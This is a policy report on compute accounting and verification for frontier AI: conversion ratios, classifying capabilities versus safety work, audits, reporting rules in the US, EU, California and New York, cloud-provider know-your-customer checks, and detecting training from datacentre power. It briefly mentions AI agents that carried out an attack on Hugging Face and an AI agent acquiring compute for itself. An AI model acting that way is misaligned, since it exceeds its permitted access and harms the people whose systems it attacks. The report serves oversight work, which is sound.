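An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and an H100 has one of 989 trillion, so an A100-hour counts as 0.315 of an H100-hour. The introduction's example run took 24 million A100-hours, or about 7.6 million H100-equivalent hours.

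Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide for some work, though. Memory speed can matter more when a chip generates text, because the chip is often idle until data arrives from memory. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory reads about 2.04 terabytes a second and an H100 about 3.35, so an A100 would count as 0.61 of an H100 by memory speed.

The choice can greatly change a company's account. Suppose a company does all its research on 50,000 H100s and serves customers with 50,000 A100s.

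| Basis of conversion | The A100s in H100-equivalents | Research share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 50,000 | 50% |
| Memory speed | 30,400 | 62% |
| Arithmetic speed | 15,800 | 76% |

Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish its conversion ratios. A regulator should go further and set one table of ratios for all companies, because a company under a cap on research would otherwise have a reason to prefer the ratio that makes its research look smallest. Arithmetic speed is the natural basis for these ratios if the regulator also uses FLOP thresholds.

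### Classifying uses and estimating idle hardware

The company then sorts its workloads by purpose, using AI classifiers and human reviewers, and estimates how much hardware was idle. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a hypothetical company, before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
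| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They label the 2% as part of customer service, but the column adds up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. Their headline figure of 66% for capabilities work also requires this, since it is 64% plus 2%. The 1% in the last column follows from the same arithmetic. Counting this use as capabilities work makes sense, because otherwise a company could produce training data under the heading of customer service.

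Idle hardware includes spare chips, broken machines and new racks that nobody has switched on. An auditor should examine this row closely. If the company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and the row accounts for 7% of their time over two weeks, it covers about 2.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours could supply 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek reported for all of DeepSeek-V3's training.

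### Capabilities research and other research

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even when it also makes them safer. This mainly includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They describe the remaining research as having minimal effects on capabilities. Work with a minimal positive effect fits both descriptions. For example, a tool that shows what a model computes internally might help researchers both catch deception and fix a failed training run, so it would have some effect on capabilities, but perhaps only a minimal one.

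Dean and Larsen admit they can't give a precise definition. They think the exact wording matters little, as long as a company can't use the exempt category for work that greatly improves its models.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from August 2026, says regulators will probably struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most research has mixed effects and a company understands its own work better than a regulator does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* says that a rule on compute shares can't be enforced without a meaningful line between inference, safety research and capability research.

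In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition under which restricting the listed activities would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies change or relabel their work to avoid the restriction. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given project. Counting all of a company's work as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but it would leave no exempt compute for safety research. It would also discourage companies from serving customers, which Westover and Sheffield value because outside access spreads power and information about what models can do.

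They therefore allow exceptions, but prefer classifying harmless work as capabilities work to classifying capabilities work as harmless. They ignore activities that use little compute. They would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these prove too hard to judge.

Counting mixed work as capabilities work could discourage safety research under a tight cap. If a regulator limits capabilities work to 15% of compute and counts a large safety experiment towards that limit, the experiment competes with the company's next product for compute. The company would probably cut the experiment first. A drafter who wants only disclosure can avoid this problem by adding a third category for mixed work.

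AI Futures Project suggests requiring publication instead of judging whether work counts as safety research. A company would use at least a set share of its compute for safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. It could still do capabilities research with that compute, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, researchers may avoid using the company's production code, which would make their safety work less relevant. AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, small enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

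### How an auditor checks the account

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. Allocation is harder to verify than amount, and each requires different evidence. Lifland similarly divides the task in two. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see went to the stated uses, and that the company has no other compute.

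The auditor should first calculate how many chip-hours the company had available. Purchase orders, leases and disposal records show how many chips it had, and multiplying that number by the hours in the period gives the total. For 100,000 H100-equivalents over two weeks, the total is 33.6 million H100-equivalent hours. If the entries in the account, including idle time, add up to only 32.6 million, the auditor has to find the missing million. Electricity bills provide a rough check on whether chips listed as idle were idle, and measurements that the operator doesn't control would provide a better one.

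When an AI company rents chips, both it and the cloud provider have records of the rental. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes an audit in which a cloud provider compiles its allocation logs and billing or usage records for each customer. That audit is meant to enforce limits on restricted customers, but an auditor can use the same records to check an AI company's account of what it rented. The account should also list the AI services the company bought, because otherwise the company could leave out research it did with another developer's model.

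The auditor then samples workloads to see whether their labels are right. The sample should be random, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen in proportion to their GPU-hours. If a share q of the GPU-hours has the wrong label and the auditor examines n entries, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of GPU-hours are mislabelled, a random sample of 300 entries has a 95% chance of including a mislabelled one, while a sample of 30 has only a 26% chance. Dean and Larsen also propose that the company publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category. That sample has a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project if one-tenth of the category's compute is mislabelled. These figures assume that the reader recognises the mistake, which is less likely with a short public description than with the code.

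The auditor also needs to recalculate a declared training figure, by repeating the previous section's comparison of design and hardware totals using the GPU-hours logged for the run. The auditor should then search the account for other jobs whose weights or data went into the model, because the recalculation would not catch a stage that the developer forgot to count.

The standard has to specify how large a difference the auditor may accept. The European Commission's 30% margin for training estimates would be far too loose for an account, which only has to count GPU-hours. A tolerance of 2% of total hours seems achievable, but a percentage permits larger absolute errors at larger companies. For the company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 2% of the hours in two weeks could supply about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. For a company ten times larger, it could supply 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.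 The standard should therefore also set a fixed limit in H100-equivalent hours, and the lower of the two limits should apply.

Dean and Larsen want the published report to describe the audit method, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. Publishing unresolved discrepancies is a good rule because the auditor then doesn't have to choose between approving a doubtful account and accusing the company of fraud.

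### Strong pressure and the 6% claim

Dean and Larsen say that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to disclose its allocation gains little by misreporting it. Under a cap, each hour of research that the company omits or mislabels allows it to do an extra hour beyond the limit.

The account's weak points are hardware it leaves out, work done elsewhere on the company's behalf, false log entries and wrong labels. Dean and Larsen worry most about outside compute and wrong labels, partly because these can happen without anyone deciding to lie. For example, a manager with a tight research budget may sincerely see a borderline project as safety work. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each report that they aren't doing either thing, and that the statement carry legal liability. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure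 has a strong reason to check it. They would first put the statement in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move it to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation.

Employees are another safeguard. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if penalties were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. CalMatters reports that the November recommendations in California would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

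Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. This figure is an estimate, not an observed error rate. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. Probably no one has tested the measures on a real company's full account either, if laboratories didn't yet keep such accounts in October 2026, a month before the proposal appeared.

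Any rule that uses the 6% figure has to specify what it is a percentage of. If a company reports using 15% of its compute for capabilities research, an error of 6% of that amount would put the true share at 15.9%. An error of 6% of the company's total compute would put it at 21%, well above Dean and Larsen's cap.

On the second reading, even the invented company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have 6,000 of them doing undeclared work all year. At 40% utilisation, those 6,000 would perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That error would be tolerable in a rule meant to slow research, because most of the reduction would still happen. But an account with that margin of error would be useless for enforcing a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, since one company could complete dozens of such runs within the margin.

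### Who may audit

California has two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up both, according to Random Lengths News. The state was originally due to certify verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

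Both laws concern auditors of AI systems and models, not auditors of compute accounts. A state that wanted audited compute accounts would first have to require them, then add the necessary skills to its standards for auditors. These skills include reconciling a lease with an allocation log, which an expert in testing models may never have done, and recognising a reinforcement learning job, which a financial auditor may not be able to do.

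The recommendations of November 2026 would give the state more control over verifiers. The state would license them and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. Officials might also assign verifiers to companies. Verifiers would have to carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

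Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* argues that even California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. If several states require audits, they should recognise each other's auditors, because few organisations can do the work.

Federal arrangements are moving faster but are less demanding. Six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, possibly before California has certified any. The accord sets no share of compute for safety research, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes, so these auditors have no allocation target to check.

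Payment is the hardest part of keeping an auditor independent. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of tokens, and OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, paid for them. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but an investigator that needs the subject's money to continue is in a weak position if they disagree about how much more work is needed. A state could collect a fee from every covered company and pay the auditors itself. CalMatters reports a proposed surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud project.

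The small pool of experts creates another conflict of interest. One of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a young field, but a standard should bar auditors from working for a company for a year or two after auditing it.

### Compute used to automate AI development

California's proposed disclosure of compute used to automate AI development is narrower than Dean and Larsen's account, since a company could comply without reporting the compute it uses to serve customers. Compute used for automation still needs to be defined, because automation involves two kinds of computing.

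Suppose research agents use 5% of a company's compute to read, write code and plan. They also launch experiments that use another 30%, while human researchers launch experiments that use 20%. The company could report 5%, counting only the agents' own inference, or 35%, counting the experiments they launch too. The inference-only figure could stay low even if agents took over nearly all the research, and the broader figure could rise just because employees started launching their usual experiments through an agent.

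The Legislature should ask for both amounts, along with the compute for experiments that people launched. The links between jobs in Dean and Larsen's log would supply all three. Reported as shares, they would be much more useful than a raw total in FLOP, which would rise every time the company bought more chips.

### Objections on cost, secrecy and misuse

Fist and colleagues want any preparatory policy to impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. A compute account has a reasonable chance of meeting that test at a large company. Renting 100,000 H100s for two weeks costs $67 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and an audit as expensive as METR's investigation would add 0.6% to that. The same audit would be a serious burden for a company with 1,000 chips, so the duty should apply only above a minimum number of chips. *Near-Term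 Verification Methods* similarly proposes limiting its audits to customers above a set number of GPU-hours, because the audits are invasive.

A fortnightly public account could also reveal trade secrets. If the research share of a company's compute jumped from 50% to 70%, competitors might correctly guess that a large training run had begun. Dean and Larsen want publication so that rivals and the public can trust a company that says it is slowing down. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than the audit. A sensible compromise is to give the regulator the full account immediately and publish the percentages a few months later. An agreement in which companies slow down only as long as their rivals do might need the figures sooner, because the delay would weaken it.

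Another of Fist and colleagues' tests is that a policy shouldn't create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. AI Futures Project replies that limits on compute shares apply to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't use them to single out one it dislikes. This is true of a simple minimum share of compute for serving customers, but it is less convincing once officials decide which projects count as safety research, because they could judge one company's projects more harshly than another's. Published classification rules and a right of appeal to a second auditor would limit that discretion.

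## Reporting by developers and cloud providers

Audited figures help a regulator only if they arrive in time. Suppose a company decides on 20 April to train a model above the legal threshold, starts on 1 May and finishes on 9 August. Under the EU's two-week rule, it must notify the European Commission by 4 May. Under a schedule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, its first notice would have been due on 15 July. The department would then have sent questions and given the company 30 days to reply, so the answers could have arrived after training ended. Under California's SB 53, the company must publish a report when it releases the model but does not have to notify the state of the run before then.

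### The choices in a reporting rule

The three schemes differ in much more than timing.

| | US proposal, September 2024 | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers and owners of large clusters | Developers | Developers |
| Trigger | Training or a new cluster, under way or planned within six months | Learning that a model crosses the threshold or will do so | Release of a model, or a serious safety incident |
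| Deadline | Every quarter | Two weeks | At release; 15 days for most incidents |
| Training compute | Not on the list of required topics | Yes, to show that the model crosses the threshold | No |
| Who sees the filing | The department, in confidence | The Commission, which publishes a list of models | The public, except for incident reports and some risk summaries |
| How long companies keep records | No period in the proposed text | Ten years, under a voluntary code | Five years for anything the developer redacts |
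| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The hardest choice is which event should trigger a report. A report on planned training gives the regulator the most time, but plans change, and a company can always say that it hadn't decided yet. A report on finished training gives the actual amount of compute used but comes too late for the regulator to set conditions on the run. A drafter can make the date of a plan easier to establish by counting the reporting deadline from when the company reserves the chips or approves the budget, because both leave a dated record.

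### The United States: one survey and two unfinished rules

President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to report their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights, and safety test results. Owners of very large clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

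The official record shows one collection of information from developers, a mandatory survey that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models (Federal Register, 2024). The Defense Production Act, a law on the industries that supply national defence, gave BIS the power to ask and keeps the answers confidential, so the public doesn't know which companies answered or whether any of them gave a training total. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold of 10^26 operations, so the survey probably collected more plans for runs of that size than reports of finished ones.

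In September 2024, BIS proposed to turn the survey into a routine:

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer.
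4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

The last step is worth copying because without it, a regulator who receives no filing can't tell whether a company has stopped training large models or stopped reporting them. The routine would also have taken little work. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to file.

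The draft had gaps, though. Its threshold applied to "any AI model training run". BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but didn't tell developers to add the stages together. A developer with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each below 10^26. BIS also left training compute off the list of topics that its questions had to cover, although it could still have asked about it.

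BIS did set two counting rules that matter in any filing. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which agrees with the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. It also measured a cluster's peak speed "without sparsity", which rules out the doubled figure that chip makers advertise for models in which half the parameters are zero.

BIS had already proposed a separate rule for cloud providers in January 2024. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their services for large AI training runs, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The rule didn't cover American customers because the executive order relied on domestic developers to report their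 own runs.

The dispute over whether cloud providers can rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models will return in any future version of the cloud rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, argued in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that they should be able to. This is reasonable for facts about the model, because providers can't normally see a customer's code. But if a provider only passes on the customer's certification, the regulator gets the same statement twice, so the provider should add the number of chips and hours from its own bills.

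Neither rule appears to have become final. In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the September proposal as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to collect the reports. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the cloud rule as a proposal.

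The cloud rule's identification requirements still have a legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that they rest on an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. He left that order in place in 2025. The duty to report large AI training came from a different order, which he revoked.

Heim and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information for studies of industry but doesn't set up a permanent reporting channel. In its September proposal, BIS tried to use that law to create one. Even if BIS had finalized the rule, a later administration could have withdrawn it. A drafter who wants comparable figures over many years needs a statute that requires them.

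### The European Union: notice within two weeks

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model crosses the systemic-risk threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the threshold has been or will be crossed, which in practice means a compute figure. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run begins, so most notices should arrive before training ends.

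The duty to notify can start when a developer learns that a model will cross the threshold, so notice can be due long before the model crosses it. In the introduction's example, 10,000 A100s run for 100 days. If the developer expects 35% utilisation, it forecasts 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't have to notify. If its engineers measure 40% after a week, they know the total will be about 1.1 × 10^25. Notice is then due two weeks later, around day 21, although the run won't pass 10^25 until day 93. A developer that never updated its forecast might claim that it didn't know until day 93. A standard can prevent this by requiring a new estimate every two weeks during the run.

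A developer can contest its model's classification in the notification, with evidence such as test results. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the challenge. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and needs new reasons.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Act allows fines for refusing to answer a request and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

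The Commission used these powers within weeks. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received the first requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests and said some developers didn't receive one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

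The requests show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but they are weak evidence of how well the notification procedure works. The Commission didn't name the recipients, and it might have left a company off the list because that company had cooperated well. There appears to be no public count of notifications, late notices or successful challenges to classification. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the two-week duty works. The Commission could publish these counts once a year without revealing any company's compute.

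### California and New York: reports without a compute figure

California uses compute to decide which developers SB 53 covers but doesn't require them to report how much they use. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, giving its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. In addition, they must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

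None of these documents has to state a model's total training compute. Developers apply the threshold themselves, and a developer that concludes its model took 9.5 × 10^25 operations files nothing that would let the state check that figure. California therefore can't tell from its own files whether the models that McCandlish described as below 10^26 would still be below it under the legal counting rule.

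SB 53's penalties have the same gap. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and false statements by large developers about following their safety frameworks. Neither prohibition clearly covers a wrong compute figure. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the cost of a large run. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost around $100 million.

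New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and large developers must file a statement with that office identifying their owners. Having a list of covered companies is an improvement on California's approach because the state at least knows whom to ask. But New York's law doesn't appear to require developers to report the total compute used in training either.

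The easiest fix for both states would be to require a confidential form, due at the same time as the transparency report, that gives the model's compute and the rule used to count it. Developers just below the threshold should file it too. If the requirement began at half the threshold, the state would see the cases where counting synthetic data or reinforcement learning differently changes whether a model crosses the threshold.

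### The cloud provider as a second source

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has a record of the rental. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes using these records under rules like those that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity. Cloud providers would do the same for the few customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model.

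The provider would first collect proof of the company's incorporation, the names of its directors and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the compute is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it. These checks should rarely delay a sale, since an order for thousands of GPUs usually involves negotiation with a sales team. They would also establish that a legal entity is behind the account. In 2023 Egan and Heim raised the possibility of an AI agent trying to acquire compute for itself, which seems more plausible after the incidents of 2026.

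The provider would then add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and convert them to FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the identity checks, the provider would end that customer's access.

When the warnings come depends on the utilisation that the provider assumes. Suppose a customer rents 38,000 H100s and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

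| Assumption | 50% warning | 80% warning | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% utilisation | Day 46 | Day 73 | Day 91 |
| Peak speed throughout | Day 16 | Day 25 | Day 31 |

The peak-speed calculation is better for warnings, because the provider needs no information about the customer's work and the customer can't cross the threshold unnoticed. Its result would be a poor figure to report as the customer's training compute, since it is almost three times too high.

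Even when calculated with the right utilisation, the provider's total covers all the computing the customer did. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as training it, so a customer who has used 10^26 FLOP may have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model there. To estimate that compute more closely, the regulator needs the developer's compute account or a way to classify the work from hardware readings.

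The provider's records are most useful for detecting a developer that reports nothing. If a customer has rented enough compute for a covered run but hasn't filed with the regulator, someone should ask why. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could ask for proof of notification before supplying the compute for such a run. This is probably the best idea in either paper, because the provider only has to check for a receipt, not judge what the customer is doing.

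#### Several providers

A customer may divide its work among several providers so that no provider's total reaches the threshold. Banks faced the same problem when customers split payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Heim and colleagues think the danger is limited for AI, because each generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above current models, a customer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one.

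With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that argument works for a run of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 1.5 × 10^26, which would take only two providers. Some customers also use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips.

Providers could compare their customer lists, but competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what they may share, or cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two lists have in common. A simpler option is for each provider to report large customers to the regulator, which could add the totals for companies with the same owner. If providers reported every customer at or above 10% of the threshold, the regulator would see every part of a 10^26 run divided equally among up to ten providers. It would also receive data on many customers far below the threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the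 computing speed available to each customer as well as the total computation used, because a high speed can reveal part of a large job long before the total does.

Shell companies make it harder to tell which accounts have the same owner. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it. Cloud providers would therefore have to collect ownership information themselves.

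#### Companies with their own data centres

Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no independent provider has records of their work. Others rent from a company that has invested in them, as Anthropic does from Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such a developer and its provider both gain from fast progress and have an unusually strong reason to collude on false reports. They suggest closer outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, where necessary, direct inspection.

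Reports from cloud providers are therefore least useful for checking some of the companies a regulator cares most about. A standard can still require the team that runs a company's own data centres to file separately from the team that trains its models. The two filings wouldn't be independent, but more people would have to cooperate to submit a false report.

#### Customer privacy

Chip-hours and chip types reveal much less than code or training data. Heim and colleagues would limit the duties to very large customers, nearly all of them companies. They suggest a provider could keep most records to itself and report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The US cloud proposal was much broader, with identity checks for every foreign customer. Critics objected to its effects on privacy and on the competitiveness of American providers.

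Foreign customers may still avoid a provider that reports to another government. Heim and colleagues propose that providers could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would then share some information. This arrangement would take longer to negotiate than a domestic rule, but it would give allied governments a reason to adopt the same standard.

Providers also need a reason to comply. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. That was a small amount for a bank, so banks were probably responding more to the evidence that regulators had started checking than to the size of the penalty.

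### Why a filing must state its peak speed

In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the calculation gives a much smaller number:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6 s) ≈ 38,000 H100s

The footnote doesn't state a peak speed. Working backwards from 60,000 chips gives about 630 trillion FLOP/s, which isn't a standard figure for the H100 but is close to 624 trillion, the 16-bit peak with sparsity that Nvidia advertises for the older A100. Using 624 trillion in the formula gives 60,600 chips. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the A100's figure for the H100's, but the footnote doesn't contain enough information to confirm this.

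The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect the paper's argument, but the same mistake in a filing could determine whether the law applies. For example, a developer might report only that it used 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation.

| Peak speed that the reader uses | Source of the figure | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 624 trillion FLOP/s | A100, 16-bit, with sparsity | 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
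| 989 trillion FLOP/s | H100, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | H100, 8-bit | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The first result is just below California's threshold and the last is three times above it.

BIS's proposed threshold for clusters was similarly ambiguous. BIS removed one source of error by ruling out sparsity, but it didn't say which number format to use. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at the 16-bit peak, or about 50,500 at the 8-bit peak. The 38,000 chips in the example are below both, so a company could have completed a reportable training run on a cluster it didn't have to report. Anyone using the list of clusters to check the list of training runs would have missed that run.

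> A filing that gives a number of accelerators shall also give their exact model, the peak speed used in the calculation, the number format for that speed, and whether it assumes sparsity. It shall explain how the developer measured or estimated utilisation.

### A workable set of filings

A standard could require a developer to file at three points:

1. **Before training.** The developer files a forecast within two weeks of reserving chips or approving a budget for a model that it expects to exceed half the threshold, and always before training starts. The forecast gives the planned compute for each stage, the expected dates, the data centres and any cloud providers.
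2. **During training.** The developer updates the forecast within two weeks if it learns that the model will cross the threshold, or if the expected total changes by more than 30%.
3. **After training.** Within 30 days, the developer files the design total, the hardware total and the range, with the counting rule and the itemised exclusions. It files again if later training adds more than 10%.

The forecast requirement starts at half the threshold because early estimates can be badly wrong. A developer that expects to use 6 × 10^25 FLOP may extend the run if it goes well. After its first filing, a developer should confirm every quarter that it has nothing new to report, as BIS proposed.

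Each cloud provider would separately report the customer's name, chip types, chip-hours and dates. The regulator could compare these reports with the developer's line by line. If the developer's hardware total were higher than its providers' records allow, either a provider would be missing from the list or one of the figures would be wrong.

The forecast is the most sensitive of these documents, because a competitor could learn from it when a new model is coming and a thief could learn where the weights will be. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but proposed receiving the first notice by email. An encrypted portal that only a few officials can access would be better. When a model is released, the public could see its name and that it exceeds the threshold. The compute total could be published perhaps a year later,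 when it has lost most of its commercial value.

Developers should keep records for as long as someone might need to recalculate a model's total compute. The EU's voluntary code has developers keep model documentation for ten years after release, which is enough for most models. But a later developer may start from the old weights, and under the counting rule recommended earlier, it must include the compute used to produce them. The original developer should therefore keep the final filing for at least ten years, and longer if it still offers the model or any successor built from its weights.

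## Measuring computation without relying on the operator

When a company runs its own data centres, it writes the training forecast, the compute account and the hosting records itself. An inspector who doubts those documents needs independent evidence. Physical measurements can provide some, because computing uses electricity and moves data, and training does both in a recognisable rhythm.

### Where the rhythm comes from

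In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on different pieces of the same batch of data. Each one calculates how the model's parameters should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange results over the network. None of them can start the next step until the exchange is over, so power drops while they wait. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published figures of about one cycle per second and a power drop of around 30%.

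Because all the chips pause together, the swing in their power draw shows up in the building's power supply. The swing is much weaker when a single chip runs alone and doesn't have to wait for others. Kimpson and colleagues measured a variation of only a few watts in an A100 drawing about 370 watts. Inference has no shared pause because customers' requests arrive and finish at different times.

### Detecting, checking and counting

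An inspector might want to know whether hardware is training a model, whether it is doing what the operator declared, or how many operations it performed. A method that answers one of these questions may be useless for another. Detecting training is enough if a treaty allows only inference in a building. But if the treaty allows training up to 10^24 FLOP, the inspector needs to count operations, because a training detector would also go off during every legal run.

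| Evidence | Task it suits | What the inspector has to trust | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply of a facility | Detecting training | A sealed meter | On simulated data |
| Current at a single chip | Checking declared work | A sealed probe and honest reference recordings | On one chip |
| Built-in hardware counters | Detecting training | The chip's own readings | On up to eight chips at a time |
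| Total energy use | Counting operations | A meter and assumptions about the work | On one or two chips at a time |
| Network traffic | Checking declared work | That no other link leaves the building | As a design |
| Saved model snapshots | Checking a declared run and its FLOP | A log inside the chip | As a proposal |
| Signed statements from secure hardware | Making the chip's readings and logs credible | The chip's design and manufacture | Important parts don't exist yet |

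### Power at the facility

A meter on the power cable is the least intrusive of these instruments because it reveals nothing about code or data. The difficulty is that the training rhythm drifts when one overheating chip or congested network link slows every other chip in the run, sometimes for hours.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore track the rhythm as its frequency changes. They cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the typical frequency in that frame. They then use an algorithm that also tracks faint tones in sonar to find the strongest continuous path through the frames, with a penalty for each jump in frequency. Training produces a strong path, while inference produces scattered peaks. In one inference example, the best path scored 0.73, below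 the alarm threshold of 0.91.

They tested this on simulated recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference instead. With the threshold set so that 1% of five-minute windows of honest operation raised an alarm, the tracker detected every training run when the frequency drifted by a small or moderate amount, and 96% of runs at the largest drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the frequency stayed constant, but only 59% when it drifted by 0.1 cycles a second.

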